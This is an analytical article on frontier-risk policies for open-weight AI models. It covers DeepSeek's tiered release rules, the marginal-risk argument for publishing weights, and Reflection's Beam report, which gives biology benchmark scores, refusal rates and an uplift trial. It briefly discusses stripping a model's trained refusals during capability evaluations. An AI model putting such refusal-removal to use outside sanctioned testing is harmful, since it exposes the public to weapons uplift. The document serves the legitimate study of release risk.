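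DeepSeek's tests without the hosted guardrail may still leave the model's trained refusals in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists evaluations designed not to underestimate a model's full capabilities. For an open-weight model, that would mean removing the refusals as well as the guardrail, and perhaps training the model further in biology.

Even a stricter text would depend on DeepSeek to enforce it. 刘 doubts that companies will keep promises they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The first real test will come when DeepSeek wants to publish a model that has reached L3.

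### Where the red lines come from

DeepSeek refers to version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, for its red-line categories. Concordia AI also tested V4 Pro for DeepSeek and published the results about a week before the policy appeared.

Version 1.0 of the framework came out in 2025. According to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's assessment from that year, the framework analyses a danger through three elements: the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the capability that enables the harm. In a biological case, these might be a downloaded copy with no monitoring, a novice with access to a laboratory, and skill at troubleshooting experiments. Changing any one of them can change the risk, so a model may be acceptable as a monitored service but not as a download. The same reasoning applies to DeepSeek's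 separate channels.

The framework sets a yellow line below each red line as an early warning. The laboratory used both in its 2025 assessment and could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry.

The framework's public summary, hosted by AI45Lab, lists three pillars: a structured way of ranking risks, evaluation based on evidence, and continued monitoring. These help a developer find dangerous capabilities, but the summary gives no instructions on training data, such as what to leave out of pretraining. The clearest Chinese advice to exclude weapons data still comes from TC260's governance framework, a separate document with a similar name.

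### The marginal-risk argument

DeepSeek's L1 depends on a marginal-risk argument, which other open-weight developers use more broadly. It has four premises:

1. A release is harmful only to the extent that it lets people do something they could not otherwise do.
2. People can already download models with similar abilities, and nobody can recall them.
3. The new model is not materially more useful for causing harm than those models.
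4. Publishing it brings benefits, such as cheaper tools, independent research and better defences.

If all four points are true, withholding the weights would prevent little harm and give up the benefits of publishing them. DeepSeek makes the fourth point, arguing that defenders can run open models locally and outside researchers can inspect them.

The first premise is sound as long as the baseline includes only what a malicious person can actually use. A closed model with strong safeguards may contain more biological knowledge than any open one, but that person can't download it and remove its refusals. Counting that knowledge as already available would make almost any open release look harmless. DeepSeek avoids this mistake by using closed models to trigger stricter treatment.

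The third premise is harder to establish, because test scores miss some ways a release can add danger. A model that matches its rivals but runs on cheaper hardware gives more people access to the same ability. Poor measurement can also hide real differences. On a test with 100 questions, a model that scores 60% could easily have scored five points higher or lower with different questions of equal difficulty.

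Developers help make the second premise true by acting on the argument. Each release is a reason to allow the next, and a company that publishes carelessly lowers the standard for everyone else. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of reference point a "baselining challenge" and an open question.

### How three releases move the baseline

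Imagine that the strongest open model scores 50 for chemical and biological ability, the leading closed model scores 70, and a fixed red line stands at 80. Three companies in turn publish a model, and each regards a gain of less than five points as immaterial:

| Release | Open baseline before | New model | Added by this release | Added since the start | Distance left to the red line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
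| Company A | 50 | 54 | 4 | 4 | 26 |
| Company B | 54 | 58 | 4 | 8 | 22 |
| Company C | 58 | 62 | 4 | 12 | 18 |

Each company can truthfully report that it added little, but together they have covered 40% of the original distance to the red line. If the pattern continued, the eighth release would score 82 and cross the line, although no company would have made what it considered a material addition.

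DeepSeek's policy handles this better than a pure marginal-risk rule. Each of the three models exceeds the strongest open model of its time, so each would be classed as L2 and need a red-line analysis, even if the gain were small.

A model's level can still change while its abilities stay the same. A model that scores 60 would have been L2 before Company A's release but is L1 after Company C's. If the leading closed model improves from 70 to 82 in the meantime, the upper boundary rises too, and a model that scores 75 drops from L3 to L2. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put leading open-weight models less than a year behind closed ones. At that pace, a model that counts as L3 today would at most match the strongest open model within a year.

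DeepSeek's system works worst when another company releases a model recklessly. Suppose that company publishes a model that scores 85, above the red line. A DeepSeek model that scores 83 would then be L1, the only level that does not list a red-line analysis among its conditions. The ordinary safety assessment might still block the model's release, but DeepSeek could fix the problem by applying the red lines at every level.

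A moving baseline has some justification, because once anyone can download a model that scores 85, withholding another that scores 83 protects the public much less than before. But this approach can only limit the harm of the latest release, and does not test whether the whole series was acceptable. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the context of use, and rejects precedent as a reason to publish. A fixed limit of that kind would at some point require a company to withhold a model while its rivals' equivalents remained available. The company would bear the full commercial cost, and the benefit would depend on whether others followed.

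### The Beam report

The American start-up Reflection applied a marginal-risk standard to Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026. Under its Open Safety Framework, Reflection rates a model's risk as "Limited" if the model does not materially expand the threats that comparable open-weight models already pose. Reflection gave Beam this rating for biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence.

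The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares Beam with 12 open models on biology. Eight are Chinese: Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash. The others are gpt-oss-120B, Muse Glimmer, Inkling 1T and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Beam's American developer therefore based its judgment of what was safe to publish largely on what Chinese companies had already released.

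All four of these tests come from SecureBio, and the scores are percentages:

| Test | Beam | Best of the other models | Reference score for human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) | 33 |
| Advanced research problems | 37.9 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) | 14 |
| Practical virology, text questions only | 52.0 | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) | 21.1 |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 61.0 | 60.7 (GLM-5.2) | 31 |

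These results give more direct evidence about the newer Chinese models than general science scores do. DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored 52% on practical virology and Kimi K3 scored 50.5%, both more than twice the experts' score. In chemistry, GLM-5.3 scored 78.2% on WMDP, the highest of the models Reflection compared, and Beam scored 62.4%.

A developer may have filtered its training data even if its model scores this high. OpenAI says it removed CBRN material from gpt-oss-120B's training data, yet that model, like every other in the comparison, scored at least 48.3% on the pathogen test.

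Reflection also tested how often models refused 398 high-risk biological requests and 144 harmless ones. Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests, Muse Glimmer 77.1% and gpt-oss-120B 61.3%. None of the eight Chinese models refused more than 35.9%. Beam still answered 97.2% of the harmless requests. About three-eighths of the high-risk requests concerned legitimate research that someone could exploit, and an expert might want a model to answer some of those.

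Reflection then ran a small trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Half could use only an early version of Beam for help, and the other half only Kimi K3. A specialist graded the plans against 14 criteria, and nobody did any laboratory work.

The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi group's average would have been about 1.1. Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant and concludes that neither model gives novices material help.

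The trial does not support a conclusion that strong. No group worked without an AI model, so the trial could not measure how much either model added to ordinary internet searches. Ten people per group is also too few to rule out a danger that depends on rare successes, and the one high score is a reason to run a larger trial. The results are consistent with Reflection's narrower claim that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3, but only weakly support it.

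Beam's pathogen score shows how the choice of rule affects a decision. Beam came first by only 0.3 points, and Reflection treated this as within the existing range. Under DeepSeek's policy, a model that matches or exceeds the strongest open model is assigned L2 and undergoes a red-line analysis. Evaluators would weigh several tests before setting the level for the whole area, and Beam trailed on most of them. Still, a tie for first place would at least count against L1.

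Reflection also advertises that Beam needs only a quarter to a third of the computing power that many similar models use to produce answers. This would lower the cost of misuse, an effect that comparing test scores alone does not capture.

According to the report, the company excluded collections of exploits, malware source code and practical attack techniques from its training data. The report describes no equivalent step for biology, where the company relied on comparing the model with others and training it to refuse harmful requests. A developer can therefore assess marginal risk in detail without having filtered the hazardous knowledge out of its training data.

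### Policies and promises at other Chinese developers

ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's policy has been described as China's first frontier-risk policy written specifically for open weights. If that description is correct, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had published nothing equivalent by early December 2026, though each may have broader or unpublished rules.

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Signatories agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, publish a safety framework, and not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, like the domestic ones DeepSeek signed that December.

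Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while security partners tested the model, an approach similar to the phased release that DeepSeek's policy asks evaluators to consider. But without a published rule, outsiders cannot tell which findings would have led Z.ai not to release the weights, or whether safety played any part in Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed.
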